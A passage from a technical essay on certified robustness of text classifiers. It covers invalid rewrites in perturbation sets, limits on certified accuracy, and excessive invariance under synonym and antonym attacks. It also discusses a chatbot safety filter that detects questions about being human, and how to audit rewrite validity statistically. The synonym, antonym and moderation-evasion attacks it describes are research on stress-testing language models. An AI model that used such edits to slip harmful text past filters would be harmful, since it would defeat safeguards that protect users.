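With c = 0.30, the limit is 70%. Some classifiers can exceed it, but only by making errors.

One bad member contaminates a whole set, so c can be much larger than the invalid fraction q. Finding c for text takes human labels, but researchers can compute it for synthetic data. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examines classifiers that label the nodes of a network partly by their links. The study generated random networks for which the best possible classifier is known, and let an attacker change a limited number of a node's links. In one setting the limit was the node's number of links plus two, enough to reconnect it completely. For 99.4% of the nodes tested, the set then included a network in which the node's most likely class had changed, so even the best possible classifier could have certificates for at most 0.6% of the nodes.

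A classifier that exceeds the ceiling must have errors inside its certified sets, and simple counting gives the smallest possible number. Suppose that a developer tests 100 source texts with certified accuracy A = 0.85 and c = 0.30. The classifier labels 85 of them correctly and has certificates for them, and 30 have contaminated sets. Only 15 texts are outside the group of 85, so at most 15 of the contaminated sets can belong to them. At least 15 contaminated sets therefore belong to correctly labelled texts with certificates, and the classifier is provably wrong on at least one member of each. In general,

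$$\text{share of sources with a certified error} \;\ge\; A + c - 1.$$

The true share in this example lies between 15% and 30%. If contamination were independent of certification, the share would be 0.85 × 0.30, or 25.5%. A classifier whose predictions often change when the meaning does would fail to get certificates for many contaminated sets, which would move the share towards 15%. When A + c is 1 or less, the bound gives no information. With A = 0.60 and c = 0.30, for example, the classifier might have no certified errors.

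This complicates comparisons between classifiers. If c is 0.30, a perfect classifier could reach a certified accuracy of 70% but no higher, so one with 85% must make errors. Above that 70% ceiling, each additional point of certified accuracy adds a point to the minimum share of sources with certified errors. Developers who choose the classifier with the highest certified accuracy may be choosing the one that responds least to changes of meaning.

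This count covers errors on rewrites, but it counts a source text once whether its set contains one such error or a thousand. The bound therefore does not measure how often the classifier is wrong on a random rewrite. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) gives a simple result for that average. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of source texts, a random rewrite changes the correct label 5% of the time, and the prediction changes between source and rewrite 2% of the time. The classifier is right on the rewrite unless at least one of these three things happens, so its accuracy on random rewrites is at least 100 − 10 − 5 − 2 = 83%. A classifier can be fairly accurate on average and still have certified errors in the sets of many source texts.

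### When two sources share a rewrite

Overlapping sets limit every classifier, not only perfect ones as contamination does. Suppose a text z belongs to both S(x₁) and S(x₂), and x₁ and x₂ have different correct labels. A classifier must give z the label O(x₁) to be correct and certified on x₁, and the label O(x₂) to be correct and certified on x₂. Since it can give z only one label, it can't be correct and certified on both x₁ and x₂.

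Generated sets can easily produce this conflict. "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" is a bad rewrite of the running example's source, which is labeled positive, but a good rewrite of "Do you enjoy talking to people?", which is labeled negative. If a test set contains both sources and the generator produces this rewrite for each, no classifier can have a correct certificate for both. If 1,000 test texts include 100 such pairs, with no text in more than one pair, certified accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

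Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, worked out the exact limit for any finite data set. They consider classifiers that give each label a probability. For a source x, let r(x) be the lowest probability that the classifier assigns to O(x) anywhere in S(x). At the shared text z, the probabilities of the two labels add up to at most 1, so

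$$r(x_1) + r(x_2) \le 1.$$

Each group of sources that have different labels and share a member gives one such inequality. Dai and colleagues prove that no other constraints apply, so linear programming finds the best achievable average. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) had already used the same idea for tasks with two labels.

With three or more labels, the pattern of overlaps matters as well as their number. Take three equally common texts with different correct labels. If one rewrite belongs to all three sets, the average of r cannot exceed one third. If each pair of sets shares a rewrite but no rewrite belongs to all three, the classifier can split its probability equally between the two possible labels at each shared rewrite, which raises the average to one half. In either case, a classifier that must give each text a single label can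 assign the original text's label to every rewrite in its set for only one of the three texts.

Limits of this kind may already matter for images. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) derived a bound from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve when the classes overlap. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they calculated that no classifier could exceed a certified accuracy of 67.49% under the alterations they considered. The best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which is within five points of the bound.

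If the shared text z has a clear label, that label differs from the label of x₁ or x₂, so at least one of the two sets is contaminated. A program can therefore find some contaminated sets without human labels for the rewrites, by looking for identical rewrites of sources with different labels. If z has no clear label, neither set is necessarily contaminated, but the two certificates still conflict.

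The absence of conflicts is much weaker evidence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a classifier can fit its training data and still be robust to changes that alter the correct label, as long as no two differently labelled examples in the data lie within the permitted distance of each other. The same holds for test data. If no negative source's set overlaps the running example's set, no conflict appears, but the certificate still covers the invalid rewrite. In the experiments with Vicuna, Casadio and colleagues verified only boxes built around positive sources. Two certificates for the same label cannot conflict, so these experiments could not have revealed contamination this way.

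Some researchers avoid the conflict by changing the robustness requirement. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) gives a point far from any other class a larger region than a point near the boundary. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires the label to stay constant around x only as far as the best possible predictor's label does. Applied to text, either approach would shrink S(x) to exclude invalid members, but the developer would have to know where the correct label changes.

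### Why no distance solves the problem

Tramèr and colleagues prove that complete knowledge of where the label changes is as hard to obtain as a perfect classifier. They call a distance d aligned with the correct labels if inputs with the same label are always closer to each other than inputs with different labels:

$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever } O(x_1) = O(x) \text{ and } O(x_2) \ne O(x).$$

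Their Lemma 4 states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that is right on every input. The proof builds each from the other. Given an aligned distance, one can build a perfect classifier by taking one labelled example from each class and giving every new input the label of the nearest example. This classifier is never wrong because the example with the right label is always nearest. Given a perfect classifier, one can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

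A learned perturbation set also defines a kind of distance. In Wong and Kolter's construction, for example, the distance from x to x' is how far the control numbers must move before the generator turns x into x'. If this distance were aligned, each source would have a radius that admitted every text with the right label and no others. By the lemma, a developer with such a generator could use it as the classifier and would not need to certify anything else.

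Clean sets are still possible, because a certificate requires much less than alignment does. It only requires a set without invalid members, and the set that contains x alone meets that condition. Alignment also constrains the distances between unrelated texts. In the robot task, a recipe and a football report are both negative, so an aligned distance would have to place them closer to each other than either is to any question about being human. The lemma rules out any method, short of a perfect classifier, that finds all the texts with the right label and nothing else. Real sets leave out some valid rewrites, admit some invalid ones, or do both.

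The lemma also applies to filters. A program that could determine whether any two texts share a correct label could classify any text perfectly, by the same comparison with one example per class. A similar qualification applies, because a filter for generated rewrites only has to compare a text with its own rewrites and can discard uncertain pairs.

Koomullil tested how well common embedding distances separate paraphrases from edits that change the meaning, using 209 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering data set. For each question, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits, and three other language models checked the results. All the meaning-changing edits lay farther from the question than all the paraphrases for only 29.7% of questions with one embedding model and 19.6% with another. For the remaining questions, no radius includes every paraphrase and excludes every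 meaning-changing edit.

Koomullil's explanation is that a negation or a changed detail may alter only one or two words of a short question, while a good paraphrase may alter nearly all of them. The results were very different in a second test on longer texts, 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens (words or parts of words), where the separation was complete in 100% and 98% of cases. Both tests measured changes of meaning, not label. Still, questions to a chatbot are usually short, so a radius in embedding space is likely to be a poor boundary for the robot task.

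### When a set that is too large does no harm

Verification often relies on deliberate overestimates. The bounding methods described earlier enclose a set of sentences in a larger shape that is easier to analyse, and nobody objects that most points in the shape are not sentences. One could defend contaminated sets in the same way, since a proof that covers a contaminated set also covers every rewrite that belongs in it.

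This is correct for claims 1 and 2. If a set T(x) contains S(x), a certificate over T(x) also covers S(x). Koomullil states a version of this for embeddings, where the certificate limits how far the paraphrases in a declared list can move from the source. Adding paraphrases to the list can only raise that limit, so it can weaken the guarantee but never overstate it. A developer who wants to know whether a filter recognises all faithful rewrites of a robot question can therefore accept some unfaithful ones in the set.

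The defence does not extend to claim 3, because an unfaithful rewrite, unlike a point that belongs to no sentence, has a correct label that the classifier can get wrong. Unfaithful rewrites also make certification failures harder to interpret. A developer whose certification fails because of a point that belongs to no sentence has lost a proof but learned nothing bad about the classifier. If certification fails because the classifier gave an unfaithful rewrite its correct label, the developer may mistake that answer for a weakness and train the classifier to stop giving it.

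Claim 2 covers only the members of S(x), so it does not cover a faithful rewrite that the generator never produces. The set for "Are you a robot?" could contain several invalid rewrites and still leave out "Am I speaking with a person?" This is a failure of coverage, which is separate from contamination. Casadio and colleagues use the term "low generalisability" for regions in embedding space that contain few or no real sentences, and they warn that certificates over such regions may have little practical value. Removing invalid members does not improve coverage, and adding more rewrites to improve coverage may bring in new invalid members.

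### When false alarms are acceptable

Casadio and colleagues offer a different defence for their own application, a classifier that acts as a safety filter in front of a chatbot. They consider a missed question more harmful there than a needless disclosure. They therefore verify only the critical class and accept that the verified regions may contain texts that do not belong to it.

A certificate for a positive source proves that such a filter raises the alarm on every member of S(x), including every member that should trigger it. Contamination therefore does not weaken the guarantee that matters, because the invalid members cause only false alarms. For example, the chatbot would answer Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation by saying that it is not human, which is slightly odd but harmless.

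In many security tasks, attackers try to change a classifier's label in only one direction. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, observe that spammers try to make spam look like ordinary mail, never the reverse. They give similar examples from malware detection and hate speech removal, and propose certificates only for the sensitive class, the one attackers try to disguise.

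But a classifier can easily obtain one-sided certificates by misclassifying inputs from the other class. Pfrommer and colleagues' classifier has an adjustable threshold, and raising it makes the classifier assign more inputs to the sensitive class. In the limit, it assigns every input to that class, so its certificates there have unlimited radius and its accuracy on the other class is zero. For example, a spam filter that blocks all mail never lets altered spam through, but it also blocks all legitimate mail. Pfrommer and colleagues compare classifiers at the threshold where accuracy on unaltered inputs is the same for both classes, so a classifier can't score better by misclassifying more of one class.

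In Casadio and colleagues' experiments, training on the boxes made the filter raise many more false alarms. With their smallest embedding model, the share of robot questions that the filter caught rose from 91.3% to 98.6%, but the share of its alarms that were justified fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. With their largest embedding model, the filter caught 99.8% of the questions, but the share of justified alarms fell from 96.7% to 60.2%. Robot questions make up half of the messages in these data. Real users ask them less often, so a larger share of alarms would be false in use. The results do not show how much of the change came from invalid rewrites and how much from the shape of the boxes.

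The defence fails when the certified class is the one that lets a message through. Suppose a moderation filter labels messages as threats or as acceptable, and the source text is "I could never hurt you." A generator that drops "never" produces "I could hurt you." If the filter is certified to label the source and its rewrites acceptable, it is guaranteed to let the threat through. Casadio and colleagues note that mistaking a 20 mph sign for a 60 mph sign is more dangerous than the opposite mistake. A certificate for a 60 mph sign, over a set that includes an image people would read as 20, would guarantee the more dangerous mistake.

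Developers often certify the permissive class, because standard certified accuracy counts test texts from every class. On a balanced test set for spam, half of the texts are ordinary mail, and a contaminated perturbation set around one of them can contain spam that the filter is guaranteed to deliver. Anyone who relies on false alarms being tolerable therefore needs a separate certified accuracy for each class.

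In some tasks, errors on any class are harmful. Labelling a positive film review negative is as wrong as the reverse. With graded labels, even a label that warns of risk can understate it. If a system kept the grades of risk that Casadio and colleagues merged in their medical data, a certificate for a query labelled "serious" could cover a rewrite that describes a critical emergency, which the system would then be guaranteed to underestimate.

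## Evidence that robust classifiers ignore real changes of meaning

A certificate over a contaminated set guarantees errors on particular texts. Training a classifier to obtain such certificates may also cause errors beyond those texts, because the classifier can learn to ignore words that should change its prediction. Keeping the same prediction when the correct label has changed is called excessive invariance. The evidence for this failure is strong for images of handwritten digits but much weaker for text.

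### How training rewards the wrong answer

Conventionally trained classifiers earn few certificates. In one of Casadio and colleagues' experiments, a verifier certified 2.56% of the boxes around robot questions for a conventionally trained filter, and 15.92% after the filter had trained on those boxes. Training of this kind corrects the classifier at the hardest point in each set. It minimises the average, over all source texts x, of

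$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell\big(x', O(x)\big),$$

where ℓ(x', O(x)) is the penalty for the classifier's answer on x' if O(x) were the right label. The formula uses the source's label O(x) for every member and never uses the member's own label O(x'). It therefore penalises every change of prediction inside the set, including the changes that would be right.

Because training uses the maximum penalty over the set, an invalid member gets far more than its share of the training. A common penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the source's label. Suppose a robot filter is 95% sure that each faithful rewrite is a robot question, for a penalty of 0.05 per rewrite. It correctly gives only 5% to Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation, but the penalty is 3.0, nearly sixty times as large. The search for the worst member picks this rewrite even if the other sixteen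 texts in the set are valid. Methods such as SAFER draw members at random, so they train on an invalid member only as often as the generator produces it.

Randomized smoothing adds invariance because a single edit can only slightly shift the vote over randomly perturbed copies of the text, however much the edit changes the meaning. CERT-ED's median certified radius on film reviews is 2, so for at least half of the reviews the certificate covers any two word-level edits, including the insertion of "not".

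Ignoring real changes of meaning may already lower accuracy on unaltered text. In Huang, Marchant and colleagues' experiments, smoothing lowered accuracy on film reviews from 93.47% to 88.26%, but by no more than about two points on their four other tasks. They suggest that the drop was larger for reviews because sentiment depends more on single words such as "not". That fits excessive invariance, but they did not test the explanation. The reviews also average 231 words, and one extra "not" in a text that long often leaves the overall verdict unchanged.

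### Handwritten digits

The argument began with images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier can resist the usual attacks and still miss changes that any person would notice. The same five researchers published fuller experiments in 2020 (Tramèr and colleagues). They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. A perturbation set here contains all images within a fixed distance of the original. One measure of distance is the number of pixels that change, and another is the largest change in any pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

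Their program turns one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. It searches the training images of other digits for the closest match to the original, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then changes the original towards that match within the permitted distance. The program does not use the classifier under test, so its images are not affected by the selection that distorts the error rates of text attacks. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

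Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as changed only if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on the same new label. People agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. With the pixel-counting distance, the program changed the label of 55 out of 100 digits, altering an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels in those 55. With a brightness limit of 0.4, it changed 37 out of 100, whereas altering digits by hand under the same limit changed 88%.

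The researchers gave these images to the classifier with 87% certified accuracy at a brightness limit of 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it matched the original labels 96% of the time and the human labels 63% of the time. On the 50 images made by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. People had relabelled 37% of the first group and 88% of the second, which leaves 63% and 12% with their original labels, so the classifier scored about what it would have scored by never changing its answer. For most of the digits, the certificate rules out any change of answer within the limit.

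Under the 0.4 limit, an undefended network recognised more of these changes than five robust classifiers did. It agreed with people on 51% of the images they had relabelled, while the robust classifiers agreed on between 8% and 27%. All six scored 99% on unaltered digits. The gap is less certain for the pixel-counting distance. Tramèr and colleagues give 80% for the undefended network and 27% to 58% for the robust ones, but in the 2019 paper the undefended network scored 54%, level with two of the robust classifiers.

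A better argument comes from a series of classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues trained against steadily larger changes. The larger the changes in training, the less often the classifier agreed with people on the relabelled images. The effect extended beyond the training limit, although robustness to ordinary attacks hardly does. A classifier trained against brightness changes of up to 0.2 did worse than the undefended network on images altered by 0.3 or more. If the same holds for text, training on a perturbation set with no invalid members could still make a classifier ignore changes of meaning outside the set.

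### Why test accuracy stays high

Tramèr and colleagues explain how a classifier can ignore such changes of meaning and still score 99%. It relies on "overly robust" features, patterns that predict the label well in a particular data set and are hard to alter, but do not determine the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is generally weak evidence that a shape is an 8, but within MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and it still does after brightness changes of 0.4.

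They make the idea precise with an artificial task. The first feature of each input is +½ or −½, and its sign is the correct label. The second is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label 50.5% of the time, barely more than chance. People who collect data tend to leave out odd cases, which strengthens accidental correlations, so they assume that the second feature matches the label 95% of the time in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature then scores 95% on test data from the same collection. It also has a large certified radius. Reversing its prediction takes a change of at least 1 to the second feature, so the prediction stays the same under any change of up to 0.99 to each feature. But a change of just over ½ to the first feature reverses the correct label, and the classifier's prediction stays the same because it ignores that feature.

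The test data contain the same accidental link, so testing on them can't reveal it. In the robot task, a filter should detect whether the user asks what the listener is, but it might rely instead on the general subject of people and conversation, which many rewrites preserve. Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation would reveal this, but only if the test set included it with the label that fits its meaning, whereas certified accuracy gives it the label of the question it was rewritten from.

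Tramèr and colleagues found further support for this account when they added small rotations and shifts to the training. These changes make accidental features less reliable, and the resulting classifiers agreed with people more often. Those trained against large brightness changes still did worse than the undefended network. Three years later, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported no known method that reduced this kind of error while preserving robustness to ordinary attacks.

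### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in text. They call an error "fickle" when the classifier changes its label after an edit that doesn't change the correct label, and "obstinate" when it keeps its label after an edit that does. They used two tasks. In the first, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the second, it decides whether two questions from Quora are duplicates.

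They trained BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, either conventionally or with SAFER's random synonym swaps, and then attacked them. The synonym attack could replace any number of words with near neighbours in an embedding space. The antonym attack could replace one word with its opposite from WordNet, and it succeeded if the classifier kept its label. For example, two questions asked about the difference between analog and digital. When the attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of them, BERT still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

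| Task | Model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | BERT | Conventional | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| | | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| | RoBERTa | Conventional | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| | | SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Duplicates | BERT | Conventional | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| | | SAFER | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
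| | RoBERTa | Conventional | 91.2% | 18.9% | 40.5% |
| | | SAFER | 91.3% | 4.9% | 46.1% |

In all four comparisons, SAFER removed most of the fickle errors but raised the obstinate error rate by 5 to 11 points. Accuracy moved by at most 1.6 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the synonym attack would have seen a clear improvement. Training with smaller batches reduced fickle errors further and increased obstinate errors further, as one would expect if the training itself causes the trade-off.

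Most of the obstinacy, however, predated the robust training. The conventionally trained models kept their label in 41% to 57% of the antonym attacks. A different method, A2T, which trains on the outputs of actual attacks, did not consistently increase obstinacy. The success rate of antonym attacks fell from 44.9% to 36.3% for BERT on duplicate questions and changed by less than 2 points in the other three comparisons. A2T also protected less well against synonyms. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of using antonyms, they found the trade-off on duplicate questions but no significant one on inference.

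No one checked the labels of the edited pairs by hand, so some of the increase in obstinate errors could come from correct predictions. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing a word with its antonym does not always change the correct answer. For example, "the weather is great, we should go out" and "the weather is bad, we should go out" both imply that we should go out. A more stable classifier is right to keep its label there, but the count treats that as an obstinate error.

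Chen and colleagues took the antonyms from a separate list, not from the synonym sets used in training. Some antonyms may have been in both, since embedding spaces often place opposites close together, but they do not report the overlap. They also report no certificates. The experiment shows that training against synonym swaps can make a classifier less responsive to another kind of edit, but it does not show that a certified classifier fails on members of its own perturbation set.

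### False alarms in the chatbot filter

Casadio and colleagues' robot filter is closer to the case at issue, because it was trained on boxes around generated rewrites and a verifier then certified some of those boxes. The sharp rise in its false alarms, described above, varied widely in size between embedding models. The table gives the published figures for three models, named by their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that half of the test messages are robot questions, as in the data set as a whole.

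| Embedding model | Training | Robot questions caught | Alarms that were justified | Other messages that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | Conventional | 91.29% | 95.68% | 4% |
| | On boxes | 98.63% | 84.97% | 17% |
| 1.3 billion | Conventional | 87.25% | 96.20% | 3% |
| | On boxes | 99.80% | 63.03% | 59% |
| 2.7 billion | Conventional | 87.29% | 96.74% | 3% |
| | On boxes | 99.80% | 60.18% | 66% |

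(A footnote in the paper swaps the definitions of the two published measures, precision and recall, but the discussion around it fits only the standard ones, which the table uses.)

With the largest embedding model, the trained filter classifies two thirds of all other messages as questions about being human. It did catch more rewritten robot questions than the conventional filter, 99.0% compared with 69.8%, but some of that gain may come from flagging so many messages.

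Invalid rewrites are one possible cause, and the medical data offer some support for it. The annotators rejected far fewer of Vicuna's medical rewrites, and the same training with the largest embedding model raised the false alarm rate on that task only from about 6% to about 15%. But the two tasks differ in other ways. For example, many of the negative messages in the robot data, such as "Are you a chump?", closely resemble robot questions, so a classifier that treats too many messages as robot questions will raise more false alarms there.

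The comparison between embedding models suggests that the boxes themselves contribute to the false alarms. All three filters trained on boxes around the same rewrites, including the same invalid ones, yet their false alarm rates after training ranged from 17% to 66%. Invalid rewrites alone cannot explain that spread. Casadio and colleagues report that the boxes for the two larger models have volumes 52 to 55 orders of magnitude greater than those for the smallest. In 30 dimensions, that makes each side about 50 to 70 times as long. Part of the difference may only reflect scale, because one embedding model can spread all sentences more widely than another. The effects of invalid rewrites and large boxes can also combine, since an invalid rewrite may stretch a box much further in one embedding than in another.

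The training also used only boxes around positive messages, which pushed the filter toward labelling messages positive. A filter that had simply become more likely to label any message positive would show the same figures. Demonstrating excessive invariance would require editing a robot question until it no longer was one, then checking whether the filter still labelled it positive. The negative test messages are separate messages, not edited robot questions, so the rise in false positives is consistent with excessive invariance but does not establish it.

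### Language models without certificates

Large language models miss changes of meaning even though they haven't been trained for certified robustness. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 programming problems with altered wording and collected 11,853 answers. Some edits reversed a key word, such as "max" to "min". Each program was run on the tests for the original problem. A pass suggests that the model solved the old problem and overlooked the edit. Only 54% of the answers to reversed problems failed these tests. When large parts of the text were deleted but the function's descriptive name was kept, the models still passed about 85% of the time. Versions that reason at length before answering reacted to the reversals no more often.

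The 54% is a rough figure. The models failed 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit, so some failures were not reactions to the edits. On the other hand, the old solution may still be correct for some edited problems. A language model made up to ten successive edits to each problem, and the failure rate rose with each one, so fewer than 54% of answers reacted to the first reversal.

Newer models still have this weakness. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first correctly, it repeated that answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which was its maker's strongest model at the time. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), models'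 scores on 158 problems often fell by more than half after a subtle change to a condition. Telling the models that the text had no mistakes and to follow it literally helped only somewhat.

Such models can also be steady under harmless edits. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that the stronger models coped well with edits that preserved meaning, but that every model tended to compute an answer to questions with an impossible premise. The network may still retain the information internally. According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), models respond internally to a negation, but often not strongly enough to change the output.

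These results show that a classifier built on a language model may miss some changes of meaning even before robust training, so any test of robust training needs a conventionally trained version for comparison. They do not show that certificates cause the problem. Yoon and colleagues also found that the more confident a model was in its first answer, the more often it repeated that answer after the negation. This may matter for certificates, which are easiest to obtain where one label leads by a wide margin. If text classifiers behave in the same way, certified texts would be those on which the classifier is most likely to overlook a "not". No one seems to have tested this conjecture.

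### The missing test

No published study appears to test a certified text classifier on texts from its own perturbation set that people have confirmed should get a different label from the original. Recent work on certificates measures other things. *CluCERT*, for example, reports certified accuracy and the success rate of attacks, and ignoring a real change of meaning improves a classifier's results on both.

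Casadio and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They rewrote the negative messages in the robot data and checked whether any of the 40,270 results fell inside a certified box around a positive message. In the worst case, 101 did, in 3 of the 3,400 boxes. The verifier had certified only about 740 boxes for that filter, so about 0.4% of the certified boxes contained a rewritten negative message. They found none in the medical data.

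These low numbers are compatible with the annotators' finding that a fifth or more of Vicuna's robot rewrites had the wrong label. The count covers only intruders from negative messages, not invalid rewrites of positive ones. It also assumes the negative labels are correct, though one message labelled negative is the scrambled robot question "are robot you you a".

The proof already shows how the classifier treats invalid members of a certified set. It is not known whether robust training also makes a classifier ignore changes of meaning where it has no certificate, either in sets that failed verification or on texts outside every set. Researchers could test this by running a conventionally trained classifier and a robustly trained one on rewrites whose labels people agree have changed, with faithful rewrites of the same sources as a control. Casadio and colleagues had both kinds of classifier,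 but their annotators rejected too few rewrites for such a comparison. A study would need several hundred label-changing rewrites to detect a difference as small as the six points that Chen and colleagues found for BERT on natural language inference.

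## Estimating the invalid fraction from a human-checked sample

To estimate the invalid fraction q, people read a random sample of members and count the invalid ones. Probability theory then limits how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. An audit of this kind has six steps:

1. Write down the population of source texts, the generator settings and the labelling instructions that q refers to.
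2. Draw source texts at random from that population.
3. For each source, draw one member exactly as the certificate's set does, with the same prompt, settings and filters.
4. Shuffle the sources and members together, and hide which texts are sources.
5. Ask at least three people to label every text for the task, independently, and allow "no clear label" as an answer.
6. Count a member as invalid if it and its source have different clear labels. Count separately the cases where either text has no clear label.

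### Which members to draw

The invalid fraction depends on how the generator samples as well as on which members the set contains. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled a language model's answers to one fixed prompt and found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. An audit at one temperature therefore does not give the invalid fraction at another.

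If the set is a short list of rewrites, the auditor should pick one at random rather than always taking the first. Vicuna's rewrites of the question about dying in your sleep start with a plain version and end with the one about kicking the bucket. One list does not establish a pattern, but if later rewrites do tend to be worse, checking only the first would miss it.

When lists differ in length, the invalid fraction also depends on how members are drawn. Suppose half the sources have two members each, all valid, and the other half have ten each, of which 20% are invalid. Drawing a source first and then one of its members gives q = 10%. Pooling all the members and drawing from the pool gives 16.7%, because sources with long lists count for more. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) makes the same distinction between an average over groups and an average over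 the units in them. Either choice is legitimate, but q here is the average over sources.

The choice of sampling distribution matters most when the set is the output of a decoder over a continuous ball of control vectors, as in Wong and Kolter's construction. The auditor samples such a set by drawing a vector z from the ball, decoding it and giving the resulting sentence to the annotators. Suppose that the ball has 30 dimensions and radius ε, and that the decoded sentence is invalid exactly when z is longer than 0.9ε. If the auditor draws uniformly by volume, 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, of the vectors fall in that outer shell. If the auditor instead draws a length uniformly between 0 and ε and then a random direction, only 10% do. The invalid fraction q is therefore 96% or 10% for the same set, although a certificate over the set is the same in both cases.

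The estimate also weights each sentence by the total probability of the vectors that decode to it. A sentence that comes from a tiny region of the ball will almost never appear in an audit, although the certificate covers it. An audit can check even less of the boxes that Casadio and colleagues drew in embedding space, because it can include only the rewrites used to draw each box, not the other texts that fall inside.

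### Labels for the task

Annotators should label each text for the task, because a similarity rating does not measure whether a rewrite has kept its label. Annotators rating similarity would have scored Vicuna's robot and medical rewrites about equally, although far more of the robot rewrites had the wrong label.

Casadio and colleagues asked annotators whether a given label was correct, which revealed the expected answer. If annotators instead label one text at a time, in shuffled order, they cannot rely on the source text, and they also catch doubtful source labels.

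In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) used a similar precaution with language models as judges. Klein showed the judges an original and an edited text in random order, without identifying which was which or what the edit was meant to change. Klein also planted errors to test whether the judges detected them. Blinding removes one source of bias, but judges can still be inaccurate. When two language models reread the negation edits that had passed, they rated 12% to 22% of them as broken or as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact.

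### The exact bound

Suppose that n members come from n independently drawn sources, and that k of them are invalid. The Clopper–Pearson interval consists of all the values of q that the count does not make implausible. Its upper end U is the value at which a count of k or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower end L is the value at which a count of k or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. As formulas, with α = 0.05,

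$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} L^i (1-L)^{n-i} = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

The interval misses the true q in at most one audit in twenty, for any sample size and any value of q. It does not rely on the bell-curve approximation, which most simple error margins use and which fails when k is small.

Casadio and colleagues' first annotator rejected the label for 10 of Vicuna's 50 robot rewrites. The confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 10.0% to 33.7%, so we can't use this sample to distinguish a generator that fails one time in ten from one that fails one time in three. The second annotator rejected 12, which gives an interval of 13% to 38%.

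A developer who only needs an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side. If the annotators find no invalid members, the formula becomes

$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The second annotator rejected none of the 50 medical rewrites, which gives a U of 5.8%. Even with no rejections in a sample of 50, as many as about one in 17 members could therefore be invalid. The table gives the number of labelled members needed for three claims, each at 95% confidence.

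| Invalid members found | To claim q ≤ 5% | To claim q ≤ 1% | To claim q ≤ 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |

A plan that passes only if the sample contains no invalid members will often fail even for a good generator. If the true q is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, a sample of 299 has a 22% chance of containing none. Even at a true q of 0.1%, the plan fails in about one audit in four. Auditors should choose n so that the audit can still pass with a few invalid members.

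Researchers sometimes forget to check whether their sample could support the claim. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, Andrew (2026) tested programs that read the order of events from synthetic medical notes. Andrew altered each note 100 times and certified the note only if the lower confidence bound on the share of unchanged answers reached 99%. At the test's confidence level, 100 successes out of 100 give a bound of only 94.8%, so no note could pass, however stable the program was. Andrew calculated afterwards that each note needed 528 alterations to have any chance of passing. A second test, with a required bound of 95% and a lower confidence level, needed only 72.

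The guarantee assumes that the auditors fixed n and the counting rules in advance. If they compute the bound after every batch and stop when they like the result, the bound will miss the true value in more than one audit in twenty. Using the same labels to choose a filter and compute the bound breaks the guarantee for a similar reason.

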